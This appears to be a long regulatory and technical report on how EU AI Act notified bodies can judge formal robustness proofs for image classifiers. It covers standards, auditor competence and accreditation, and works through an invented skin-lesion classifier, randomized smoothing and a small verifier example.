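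The provider's reasons for its radius need the most attention. For example, the provider might write that noise in the product's camera changes each pixel value by at most 0.004, so a radius of 0.0083 is about twice what the product needs. The assessor can test this by photographing the same object repeatedly and measuring the differences. If the provider writes only that researchers often report radii of this size, it hasn't shown that the radius is large enough for this camera.

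Following Part 2 counts in the provider's favour because it shows that the claim has a defined domain and property. It doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and a provider isn't at fault for using another sound method.

Assessors should also check any claim that a standard is "harmonised" against the Official Journal. A table in the February 2026 review by Mavroyiannos and colleagues marks several standards as harmonised and links them to the AI Act, including one on risk management, but the Commission hadn't yet cited any standard under the Act. A provider could copy such a table into its file in good faith and claim a presumption of conformity that doesn't exist.

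### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check

A provider may also submit a certificate showing that its AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor examined how the provider manages AI, and some of what the auditor saw may concern the proof. The auditor's organisation must meet a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006.

Suppose the company behind the cat-and-dog classifier is being audited. The auditor picks the report that gives a radius of 0.0083. The head of testing signed it on 3 March, and the company's written procedure names her as the person who approves proofs. The procedure also requires a second engineer to review the assumptions, and his notes are on file. But the procedure requires a new proof after any retraining, and although the company retrained the classifier on 10 May, the newest proof in the folder is still the one from March.

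The company is selling a model that nobody has proved anything about, which is a serious fault that the auditor can find without mathematics. A notified body would want to know about it before spending a week on the theorem.

Now suppose the company did produce a new proof on 12 May, with the right signature and a fresh review. But the engineer entered weights half the size of the retrained classifier's, so the report gives a radius twice the true one. Every record the auditor asks for exists and is genuine, so the company passes. To find the mistake, somebody would have to compare the weights in the proof with those in the product and redo the calculation. That is an assessment of the product, which a management-system audit doesn't require.

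The audit can't show that the theorem is relevant either. The second engineer's notes might correctly record the proved radius even though customers use a brighter lamp that the proof doesn't cover. The auditor can check that someone was responsible for considering lighting, but not whether that person was right.

A bad audit result can therefore count heavily against a proof, while a good one adds only a little support. Still, if the auditor sampled the right records, a good result gives the assessor some reason to believe that the proof applies to the current version of the model and that the company will produce a new proof after the next retraining.

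The company partly determines how much the auditor examines. BSI (2026), the British standards body, notes that organisations can choose which of the standard's controls to apply. They record the choice in a statement of applicability. The certificate also has a scope, which may cover only one department or product line. An assessor should read both before relying on the certificate, because they may not cover the classifier.

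### ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as evidence under the Act

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both concern how an organisation works, and a provider can follow both, but only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity for the quality management requirements it covers. ETUC reported in February 2026 that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't intended to be harmonised under the AI Act. The two may soon be easier to confuse, because CEN and CENELEC were then consulting on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, which would put "EN" in front of its number without giving it any effect under the Act.

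ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 also differ in content. BSI compared them and found nothing in the standard on a strategy for regulatory compliance, reporting serious incidents, or communicating with authorities and notified bodies. BSI sells standards and audits, so it benefits when customers want both, but anyone can check these gaps against the text of Article 17.

The missing duties could matter after a proved guarantee fails. If a product changed its answer inside a proved radius and somebody was harmed, either the proof was wrong or the product didn't match it. A company with a quality management system built for Article 17 should report the incident to the authorities, but ISO/IEC 42001 alone doesn't require it to.

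The standards also differ in how closely they deal with individual products. Article 17 calls for design, verification and validation procedures for the AI system itself, and BSI describes EN 18286 as the standard designed to meet that article. BSI says ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements only for the general process. An assessor working with EN 18286 should therefore expect to find a verification plan for this particular classifier that includes the proof, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might see only the company's general rules for verification.

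A provider could meet either standard without catching the mistake in the weights. It could follow EN 18286 fully and still submit the report with the wrong radius, and its quality management would be presumed to conform. An assessor who wants to know whether an audit covered the proof should ask for the full audit report as well as the certificate, because the audit report is more likely to show which records the auditor sampled.

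## Deciding whether the assessor is competent to take the case

Before a notified body asks a provider for audit reports or model weights, it has to check whether anyone on its staff can judge a proof. Many bodies that know toys or medical devices well have probably never seen one. A body that lacks this expertise can turn the case down, bring in someone who has it, or take the case and give the proof no credit.

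The last option can be defensible, because proofs are optional under Article 15 and good tests may be enough for a sound decision. But if the provider has submitted a proof and hardly any tests, the body needs either more tests or someone who can read the proof.

### What Article 31 requires

Point 10 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, the Commission's online text of the rules for notified bodies, requires a body to carry out all its tasks with "the requisite competence in the specific field", whether it does the work itself or someone else does it under the body's responsibility. A body that hires an expert therefore remains responsible for the expert's work.

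Point 11 requires the body to have enough in-house competence to evaluate the work that outsiders do for it. The body must also have "permanent availability" of staff, including technical and scientific staff, with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A standing agreement with a university statistician might count towards this, but phoning one only when a difficult file arrives probably wouldn't.

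Neither point mentions mathematics. The "specific field" could mean medical imaging, machine learning or the verification of neural networks, and the Act doesn't say how narrowly to read it. The most sensible reading is that the field depends on the evidence the body intends to rely on. The body would then need somebody who understands proofs if it wants to count a proof as evidence, but only people who understand tests if it relies on tests alone.

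The in-house person doesn't have to be as skilled as the outside expert. Suppose a laboratory reports that a verifier proved a claim for 480 of 500 photographs and ran out of time on the other 20. Someone at the notified body has to know that the classifier may also be robust on those 20, and that the result doesn't mean the classifier is 96 per cent accurate, because its answer for a photograph can be provably stable and still wrong. They should also know to ask how long the laboratory let the verifier run. This takes some training, but much less than writing a verifier does.

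Article 31 applies only to notified bodies. When providers assess their own systems, the Act has no comparable test of whether the employee who approves a proof understood it. Under Article 4, as amended in July 2026, providers must support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What a designation covers

A designation under the Act covers particular types of AI system, and a body may assess only those types. The July 2026 amendment added a list of codes for them, in a new Annex XIV:

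- Product codes begin with AIP. There is one for each product law in Section A of Annex I, and AIP 0111 stands for medical devices.
- Biometric codes begin with AIB and cover remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.
- Technology codes begin with AIH. Several go by the kind of data, such as text, signals and audio, or images and video (AIH 0204). Others cover rule-based systems, systems that learn from their environment, generative AI, and emerging types such as agentic AI.

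A body that wants to assess an image classifier sold as a medical device would look to codes AIP 0111 and AIH 0204. These codes would be the same whether the provider supported its robustness claim with 5,000 test photographs or with a theorem, so a designation for image systems is not evidence that the body can judge a proof.

The codes also separate things that are mathematically similar. A verifier treats both a photograph and a sound recording as lists of numbers, so someone who can check a proof about one can often check a proof about the other. Judging whether the claim matters to a radiologist or a hearing-aid user is a different skill, and the codes are more useful there.

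The Commission can add codes to the list or move them between categories, but the list classifies AI systems, so a code for a kind of evidence would fit badly. The Commission plans guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies, which would be a better place to deal with proofs. Until then, a provider or public authority has to ask the body who will read the formal statement and what similar work that person has done.

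### What accreditation adds

Accreditation is a separate check in which a national accreditation body, a public authority, attests that an assessor meets a published standard for a specific kind of work. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, describe it as the preferred way for notified bodies to demonstrate technical competence. It can also bring a presumption of conformity with the Article 31 requirements that the standard covers.

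The standard the assessor meets makes a large difference. For assessments under Annex VII, the association of European accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, because these assessments include a review of the technical documentation as well as a quality audit. The preference isn't binding, but Jacobs and colleagues agree with it.

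ISO/IEC 17065 also separates evaluating a product from deciding whether to certify it, and the person who decides must not have done the evaluation. For a proof, one competent person isn't quite enough, because if the evaluator is the only employee who can read the formal statement, the person who decides has to take the evaluator's word for it.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to show that its methods work for their intended use. Accreditation covers specific activities, so a laboratory accredited to test camera sensors isn't automatically accredited to run a neural-network verifier. To add that method, it would need examples with known answers. It could start with the cat-and-dog classifier, because anyone can calculate its radius of 0.0083 by hand and compare it with the verifier's output. It would also need harder examples, because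 a verifier can handle a weighted sum correctly and still fail on a deep network.

Bodies that audit management systems work to ISO/IEC 17021-1, but Jacobs and colleagues write that accreditation to this standard alone doesn't make a body competent to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the standard's specific competence criteria to the newness of the certification market. The final draft (ISO, 2025) has clauses on generic technical competence, determining what specific technical competence is needed, external technical experts, and how much time an audit should take.

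NABCB (2026), India's accreditation board for certification bodies, requires each body to define its own competence criteria for staff, in line with ISO/IEC 42006, and does not divide accreditation by sector. An accreditation from NABCB therefore doesn't show whether the auditors understand medical images, bank loans or mathematical proofs. The criteria should be documented, because NABCB's checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), has a column in which the certification body lists the document that meets each requirement. An assessor who wants to rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can ask for these criteria and for the names and backgrounds of the audit team.

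### Dividing the work

Few people can do all the work of judging a proof, but it splits fairly naturally into five jobs. The law doesn't divide it this way, so the last column is a judgement about what Article 31 allows and what is wise.

| Job | Who could do it | Can a notified body subcontract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the formal statement and putting it into plain words | A mathematician or computer scientist with some training in formal methods | Better kept in-house |
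| Judging whether the claim matters for the intended use | A product specialist, such as an imaging engineer, with advice from users | The advice, but not the judgement |
| Re-running the tool | An engineer who knows verifiers and has suitable computers | Yes |
| Checking the statistics | A statistician | Yes |
| Inspecting the deployed software | A software assessor or security tester | Partly |

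Reading the statement should stay in-house because everything else depends on it. If a body's staff can't say in plain words what the provider proved, the body can't properly instruct a laboratory or evaluate its report, which point 11 requires. It also can't tell its own product specialists what to compare with the product's intended use.

Bodies that assess medical devices should already be good at that comparison, because they know how clinics use equipment and what goes wrong there. Many probably also have access to statisticians, because manufacturers submit clinical studies. A statistician who is new to robustness certificates would still need some time to learn what the sample consists of.

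Re-running the tool is the easiest job to outsource, because the skill is rare and the instructions can be exact. The body can tell a laboratory to run a named version of a verifier on a given weights file for 50 photographs the body has chosen, and to report every result, including inconclusive ones.

There is some legal doubt about whether a notified body can have an outside laboratory re-run a proof. Where the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, Annex VII says that it shall "itself directly carry out" adequate tests (quoted in BSI's 2026 position paper on the amendment). *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, reads this more loosely, as letting bodies run tests themselves or commission them. Re-running a proof may not count as a test in this sense. A cautious body could have one of its own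 employees direct the run and record the results, using the laboratory's computers and staff. Article 33 of the Act also requires the provider's agreement before a body subcontracts any of its work, so a provider can refuse a particular laboratory.

When the work is divided, everybody can do their part correctly and nobody may notice a mistake between the parts. In the earlier example of the halved weights, a laboratory that re-ran the calculation on the file it received would get the same wrong radius and confirm the report. The statistician and the imaging engineer would have no reason to object. Only the person inspecting the deployed software could find the mistake, and only if someone had asked for the weights in the product to be compared with those in the laboratory's file. One person at the notified body should therefore be responsible for the whole chain.

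A body can test its arrangement beforehand by giving the team practice files with planted mistakes. One file could contain the halved weights, and another a correct proof for a camera whose lamp is brighter than the proof allows. If the team approves both files, the body isn't ready for a real case. The test would take a few days and would reveal more about the team's competence than a list of university degrees.

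AI tools may make some of these jobs easier. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* describes a panel at a RAPS conference in Barcelona that discussed how notified bodies and manufacturers already use AI. An assessor could ask a model to translate a formal statement into plain language or to set up a verifier. DAkkS and its British counterpart, UKAS, treat the adoption of AI in assessment procedures as a significant change that an accredited body must report to its accreditation body, and the existing requirements continue to apply. Article 31 also requires the notified body to keep what it learns confidential, so staff would have to be careful about uploading a provider's weights to an outside service. Point 11 requires knowledgeable personnel, so a tool can't replace the people on the case.

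### How many bodies are ready

The public announcements so far concern accreditation rather than designation. In March, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first to be accredited for AI biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch accreditation council granted the accreditation, which covers the same three kinds of system as the AIB codes. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds.

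DEKRA can't issue approval certificates under the Act until a member state has designated it, and neither company's announcement mentions a designation. A provider could easily assume that it already can, because DEKRA describes itself as authorised to conduct conformity assessments. Before signing a contract, a provider should look the body up in the Commission's database of notified bodies and check its codes.

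There are probably still no bodies designated under the AI Act for medical devices. Team-NB writes that designation procedures can't begin until the EU and the member states have adopted implementing acts, which it thought might happen in early 2027. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for choosing their national authorities. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that Germany's upper house has cleared the way for the country's implementing law.

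Under a transitional rule in the 2026 amendment, a body already notified under a Section A product law, such as medical device law, may at first assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act. This applies only if its existing notification shows that its independence, impartiality and competence were checked against points 4, 5, 10 and 11 of Article 31. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

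BSI, which runs a notified body, doubts that this condition makes sense for competence. When authorities assessed the staff of medical device bodies, they checked whether those people could assess medical devices. They didn't check for the skills the AI Act requires, because the Act didn't exist yet. Team-NB was more confident in its 2025 paper. It pointed out that notified bodies have assessed AI in medical devices for years, and expected the main difficulties to be administrative and legal.

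Both could be right, since a body can have years of experience that no authority has formally checked. But the transitional rule requires evidence in the existing notification, so experience alone may not be enough. A body may also have assessed AI devices for years without reading a mathematical proof.

It is also unclear how long the transitional power lasts. An explanatory paragraph in the amendment gives a period of 18 months from 27 July 2026, while the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. If the power ends after 18 months, medical device bodies without a designation will lose it about six months before the Act's requirements start to apply to their products in August 2028. The article's wording suggests that a body that has applied in time can continue, but this isn't explicit.

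The timetable is tight on either reading. If procedures start in early 2027, as Team-NB hoped, authorities will have about a year and a half to designate the bodies, which will have to assess the devices in the same period. Team-NB expects bottlenecks and says the lack of harmonised standards will make each assessment more complex. BSI worries that a fixed deadline could push bodies into rushed designations that strain their resources and lower the quality of assessments. It wanted authorities to treat designation as an extension of a body's existing scope and check only the AI-specific skills.

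The amendment allows a single application under the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for one, and BSI says the Medical Devices Regulation doesn't. Both organisations speak for companies that would gain from a simpler procedure, though the dates are easy to check. A notified body under this pressure is unlikely to make expertise in proofs its first priority.

### Specialist laboratories and shared experts

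One answer is to concentrate the expertise in a shared laboratory. Suppose 20 notified bodies each receive two robustness proofs a year. A specialist at any one of them would spend most of the year on other work and could easily get out of practice. Staff at a laboratory serving all 20 would see 40 proofs a year, learn which mistakes are common and treat similar claims alike. Providers would also gain less from choosing a lenient notified body if the same laboratory re-ran the proof in every case.

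Sharing expertise has precedents. For accreditation under the Cyber Resilience Act, DAkkS works with Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). Applicants must attend a session with that office to agree the scope of their accreditation. The AI Act has a scientific panel whose experts member states can call on for a fee. That panel helps public authorities, so a notified body can't send it a proof directly, but a similar pool for notified bodies seems reasonable. In security certification, accredited laboratories already judge mathematical proofs.

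One argument against a shared laboratory is that it might buy the computers and hire the specialists but get few customers, because proofs are optional. If it closed, the notified bodies that depended on it would lose access to its expertise. A single laboratory could also repeat one mistake in every case, whereas 20 bodies working separately would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

Finding independent experts could be harder than funding them. The people who best understand a verifier are often those who wrote it, and providers may well have hired some of them to help with their proofs. Article 31 bars a notified body and its assessment staff from direct involvement in developing high-risk AI systems and from consultancy that could compromise their independence. Subcontractors have to meet the same requirements, which could rule out many of the best candidates in a small field.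 A provider may also object to sending its weights to another company.

The most serious objection is that a laboratory examines the proof but not the product. It can confirm a radius of 0.0083 without knowing that the clinic has a brighter lamp. A notified body that has nobody able to question the laboratory's report will see it as authoritative, and may give the proof more weight than it would have given the provider's own report.

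On balance, a shared pool of experts looks like a better way to start than a dedicated laboratory. It costs little when no proofs arrive, and notified bodies could replace an expert who has a conflict of interest. The experts could re-run the tool and check the statistics. Each notified body that wants to accept proofs as evidence would still need its own people to read the formal statement and compare it with the product.

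## Establishing exactly what has been proved

From here on, this report uses an invented company and its robustness file as an example. The company sells software that labels photographs of skin lesions "suspicious" or "benign", and general practitioners use it to decide whom to send to a dermatologist. The software is a medical device that a notified body has to assess. On the first page of the robustness file, the company writes that "the model is certified robust", with "62% certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 0.5" on 500 test images.

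The phrase "certified robust" is too ambiguous to check on its own. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers use "certified" in three ways. It can refer to training a model to keep its worst-case error low, to the share of test inputs on which a finished model is both right and provably stable, or to a check that runs on every new input and withholds the answer if the proof fails. The company's 62 per cent is a share of test inputs, but a doctor who reads "certified robust" may well expect a check on each patient's photograph.

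### Writing the claim out in full

A claim that someone can check has to specify the model, the inputs, the changes, the output and the degree of certainty. Suppose the assessor finds the details scattered through the company's file:

| Part of the claim | On the first page | Elsewhere in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "The model" | Version 2.3, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each photograph |
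| Inputs | 500 test images | Photographs from two hospitals, 400 of benign lesions and 100 of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer |
| Changes | Euclidean radius 0.5 | Any change of size less than 0.5 to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Output | Nothing | The label, which must be correct and stay the same |
| Certainty | Nothing | 99.9 per cent confidence for each image |

The full claim is much less impressive than the one on the first page. The company claims that, for 310 of the 500 test photographs, version 2.3 with its majority vote gives the correct label to the photograph and to every image at a Euclidean distance of less than 0.5 from it. The company has 99.9 per cent confidence in each of these 310 results.

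The majority vote matters because the company used randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a theorem about the classifier that votes, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the underlying network run once on a clean photograph. The voting classifier can also decline to answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, one of the paper's voting classifiers abstained 12 per cent of the time with 100 noisy copies of each image and 1 per cent with 10,000.

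The first page also omits what happened to the other 190 photographs. The classifier may have mislabelled them, abstained, or labelled them correctly with a radius that was too small. In the ImageNet experiment, the classifier labelled 67 per cent of images correctly, but only 49 per cent both correctly and with a radius of at least 0.5. The remaining 18 per cent or so were labelled correctly but were not provably stable at that radius. An assessor needs the same breakdown for these 190 photographs, because wrong diagnoses would be much worse than correct ones with small radii.

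### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues divide the problem into "robustness of what", the performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes it has to withstand. The AI Act leaves both questions open. They argue that current and planned standards do too, because these treat neural networks as a uniform block and give little help in choosing changes, metrics and thresholds for a particular use. No standard published since they wrote in November 2025 has answered these questions.

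Checklists don't necessarily help establish what has been proved. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into concrete checks. For robustness, these include stress tests, monitoring for data drift, deliberate attacks by testers, and a review of whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. None of them requires the provider to state a perturbation set, so an assessor could complete the list without finding out what the radius of 0.5 applies to.

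The skin classifier's robustness claim should be about finding melanomas. The 310 successes could be 300 of the 400 benign lesions and 10 of the 100 melanomas, in which case the certified accuracy for melanomas is 10 per cent. A classifier that answers "benign" to every photograph would find no melanomas but score higher on the company's measure. It would be right on 400 of the 500 photographs and its answer would never change, so its certified accuracy would be 80 per cent at any radius. The assessor should ask for separate figures for each class before discussing the radius.

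Assessors also need to check which output the proof covers. If the software shows the doctor a risk score as well as a label, the score could fall from 95 to 51 per cent without contradicting a proof that the label stays "suspicious". A doctor with a long waiting list might treat those two scores very differently.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the "to what" question by comparing two similar-looking studies of medical image classifiers. One classifier detected kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of deliberate attack. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams reported how well their classifier separated sick from healthy before and after the change. Neither team could have used the other's test to answer its own question, because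 one was studying robustness to attack and the other robustness to a change in where the images came from.

### What a radius of 0.5 covers

The skin classifier takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If a change of size 0.5 spreads evenly over the image, each value moves by 0.5 / √150,528, or about 0.0013. That is about a third of one grey level, the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

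The radius allows larger changes if they affect fewer values:

| Change | Euclidean size | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value moves by 127 grey levels | 0.498 | Yes |
| 16,000 colour values move by one level each | 0.496 | Yes |
| The whole image gets one level brighter | 1.52 | No |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| Every red value rises by 18.5 levels | 16.3 | No |
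| The lamp gets 20 per cent brighter (all values start at 0.6) | 46.6 | No |

The third row is √150,528 / 255. The fourth is √3, because a pixel has three colour values and each moves by 1. No human would notice either change, yet both fall outside the radius. The claim is mainly about somebody tampering with the image file between the camera and the classifier. It is up to the company to argue that this is a realistic threat in a doctor's surgery.

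### Lighting, blur and a change of camera

Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, measured the effects of some image changes that occur when skin classifiers are used. They trained two networks to tell melanoma from other lesions, then degraded the test images step by step. One network, set to catch 84 per cent of melanomas, correctly cleared 85 per cent of the other lesions on unaltered images. That figure fell to 84 per cent when the red values were raised by 18.5 levels, 82 per cent when the images were made 20 per cent brighter or darker, 72 per cent when they were made 40 per cent darker, and 35 per cent under the heaviest blur.

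The red shift is more than 30 times the company's radius and did almost no damage overall, while blur did a great deal. Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how much damage a change does. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) shows this with a standard set of artificially degraded 32-by-32-pixel images. Fog and brightness changes in that set are similar in size, but fog lowers accuracy much more. For one kind of warping, the average distance falls from 7.37 at the mildest setting to 4.76 at the most severe.

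The mildest brightness change in that set has size 2.26. The same change per value would have size about 16 on a 224 by 224 image, because that image is seven times as wide and as high. The mildest blur has size 0.43 and would just fit inside a radius of 0.5 on the small images, but a blur with the same average change per value would have size 3 on the company's images.

A change of camera is even harder to express as a distance. Two photographs of the same mole from different phones don't line up pixel by pixel, so the distance between them mostly reflects framing. A test can measure the effect of a new camera directly. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier trained on images from dermatoscopes, the magnifiers dermatologists use, on 350 lesions photographed both through a dermatoscope and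 as ordinary close-ups. A study like this is more informative than any radius for a product that doctors will use with their own phones.

Mangal and colleagues would object to dismissing the radius. They regard robustness to small, bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, since a model whose output changes because of invisible differences is probably relying on the wrong features. In the 2021 experiments, training a network to resist worst-case changes of size 0.1 also improved its average accuracy on blur, noise and other much larger changes, but reduced it on fog and contrast, and slightly on brightness. Lighting is one of the main things that will vary between surgeries, so for this product the radius can't replace a test with different lamps.

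### How readers misread the figure

The company has certificates for only 310 photographs, and the next patient's isn't among them, so the easiest mistake is to apply the result to all images. If the 500 photographs were a random sample of those that doctors will take, the company could estimate that about 58 to 66 per cent of future photographs would also qualify, but not which ones. It could in principle compute a certificate for each patient while the doctor waits. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, computing a certificate took 110 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds for an answer without one.

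People also mistake a stable answer for a correct one. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses "robust" for a stable answer and "robustly correct" for one that is also right, but a provider may not make this distinction. If the company had written that its model was "provably robust on 90 per cent of test images", that could be true alongside the 62 per cent figure. The classifier would then be wrong, and provably stay wrong, on 140 photographs, some of which could be melanomas that it calls benign.

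Errors in units are harder to notice. Many networks first normalise their input by subtracting an average from each value and dividing by a typical spread. A radius measured after this step has to be multiplied by the divisor to convert it to raw units. The usual ImageNet divisors are about 0.225, so if the company measured its 0.5 after a normalisation like that, the radius on the real photograph would be about 0.11, and everything in the table of changes, including the first two rows, would be more than four times too big. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the noise before normalising. When they compared their method with older ones, they had to adopt the older preprocessing, and they warn that those radii aren't comparable with the rest of their results.

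Image size has a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues prove that a smoothed classifier for small images can be used on larger ones by first averaging each two-by-two block of pixels into one. It then gives the same answers with twice the certified radius, even though the classifier itself has not improved. A competitor with a radius of 0.5 on images half as wide and half as high has therefore arguably shown more than the skin company has.

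Finally, 62 per cent isn't the probability that the product operates safely. The classifier may be right about many photographs that have no certificate, and a lamp or a blurred lens can take a photograph far outside the radius. An assessor therefore can't conclude that 620 of 1,000 patients would get safe results and 380 unsafe ones. The number of patients harmed depends on the ordinary error rate, how often photographs are poor, and what doctors do with the answer.

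### Proofs about rotation, blur and camera movement

A provider can choose a more relevant perturbation set. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes certificates for pixel changes, for geometric changes such as rotation, and for changes of meaning that a generative model produces. Rotation is a natural choice for skin images because a mole has no top or bottom and doctors hold their phones at all angles. *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification* describes an experiment in which small artificial changes, including rotation and zooming, switched the answer between melanoma and benign in 3.5 to 12.2 per cent of cases.

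A rotation proof replaces 150,528 limits with a single range of angles. As the angle varies, each pixel's value follows a complicated curve, and a program encloses that curve between two straight lines. A verifier tries to show that the classifier labels every image between the lines correctly. Some of those images don't correspond to any rotation, so the proof can fail even if the classifier labels every rotated image correctly. Splitting the range into small slices excludes some of these extra images but adds a calculation for each slice.

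Proving robustness to changes such as rotation used to be very slow. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA compared their new tool, Super-DeepG, with the older DeepG on 32 by 32 pixel photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees either way. Both tools proved the claim for 65 per cent of the images, but DeepG needed about 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG less than 8 seconds. A third tool, FGV, proved it for only 23 per cent on the same network, so a low percentage can be due to the tool rather than the network.

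Results on harder images are still modest. For a network not specially trained for rotation, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees either way for 18 per cent of TinyImageNet images, which are 64 by 64 pixels. The skin photographs each have about 12 times as many values. Combining changes takes still more computation, because if a rotation range needs 10 slices and a brightness range another 10, a proof about both together needs 100 combinations. Two separate proofs take less computation, but they don't cover a photograph that is both tilted and dark.

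Other realistic changes need extra assumptions. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) prove robustness to camera movement, which they say pixel distances and simple rotations can't capture. Their method generally requires a flat scene, a known lens and an unobstructed view as the camera moves. These conditions suit a runway or a traffic sign, and perhaps a mole on someone's back, but not a mole on the side of a nose.

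Verifiers can't always handle the formula for blur. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial project on detecting wildfires, trained a second network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur formula and put it in front of the detector. The proof is then about the imitation, and *veriFIRE* argues that the difference between the imitation and the formula is negligible next to the sensor's own noise. An assessor would want to see the measurements behind such an argument.

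All these methods require somebody to pick the changes in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) instead derives these from the data. The method finds the 500 images most similar to the one under test, works out how they differ from each other, and adds more noise in those directions. On a smile-detection task, one noise setting gave 92 per cent certified accuracy, against 45 per cent for the standard method.

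The two percentages concern different perturbation sets, though, so this isn't simply a doubling of robustness. The new guarantee covers only variation that the comparison images contain. If the skin company took all its photographs under one hospital lamp, the method couldn't learn how other lamps affect the photographs. The theorem also keeps the noise pattern fixed at the one computed for the original image, so a product that computes a new pattern for every photograph isn't quite the classifier in the proof.

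### Questions to put to the provider

A company that understands its own proof should be able to answer these in a few pages:

- Which exact version did you prove the claim about, and does the product give its answers in the same way, including the majority vote?
- Who chose the 500 photographs, and how? What are the figures for melanomas and benign lesions separately, and for different skin tones and cameras?
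- What happened with the other 190? How many were wrong, how many had no answer, and how many were right with a smaller radius?
- Did you measure the radius before or after normalisation, and at what image size? By how many grey levels can the whole photograph brighten before the proof stops applying?
- Which output has to stay the same: the label, the risk score or the advice to the doctor? Does the claim require it to be correct?
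- Why 0.5? Which event in a surgery, or which attack, produces changes of that size?
- Which changes do you expect in use that fall outside the proof, and what tests have you done on them?
- How certain is each result, and which assumptions about the software and hardware does it depend on?

The assessor can then write the claim in one paragraph and ask the company to confirm it in writing. It helps to attach three versions of one test photograph: the original, a version with the most visible change the proof covers, and the same lesion under a different lamp. If the company won't confirm the paragraph, the assessor should settle the wording before paying anyone to re-run the proof.

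## Checking a proof made by a neural-network verifier

Once the company has confirmed the wording of a claim, the assessor can check whether it is true. The skin company's 62 per cent comes from randomized smoothing, which needs a separate statistical check. Suppose the file also has an appendix on the underlying network, run once on each photograph without the majority vote. For each of the same 500 photographs, the company used a verifier to try to prove that the network's label is correct and stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than one grey level. The appendix lists 240 photographs as "verified", 60 with a counterexample and 130 as "timeout". The network mislabelled the other 70 even with no change to the photographs.

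Each of those 240 proofs involves too many sums to check by hand, but the method is easy to follow on a network with two inputs.

### How a verifier works

This small network turns two inputs into two scores and compares them:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- margin = h2 − h1

The function max(0, z), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Many real networks use it throughout. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 1.0, so the network picks the second class with a margin of 0.8.

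The quickest method uses interval bounds. Suppose each input may move by up to 0.1, so x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The largest possible x1 − x2 is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h1 is at most 0.4. The smallest possible x1 + x2 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so h2 is at least 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the network gives the same answer for every input in the perturbation set.

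The true minimum is 0.6. The calculation gave a lower number because it used x1 = 0.7 to make h1 large and x1 = 0.5 to make h2 small, and x1 can't have both values at once. If each input can move by up to 0.2, h1 is at most 0.6 and h2 is at least 0.6. The guaranteed margin is then 0, so the calculation doesn't prove robustness, even though the true minimum is 0.4.

Linear bounds lose less precision because the verifier keeps a formula in x1 and x2 for each neuron instead of only a range. When the inputs move by up to 0.1, x1 − x2 never goes below 0, so h1 is exactly x1 − x2. The margin is then (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.6.

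When they move by 0.2, x1 − x2 runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and h1 has a bend at 0. The verifier draws a straight line above the bend, from 0 at one end of the range to 0.6 at the other:

h1 ≤ 0.75 × (x1 − x2) + 0.15

Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of 0.25 × x1 + 1.75 × x2 − 0.15. This bound is smallest at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2, where it equals 0.3. Since 0.3 is positive, this proves the claim that interval bounds couldn't prove.

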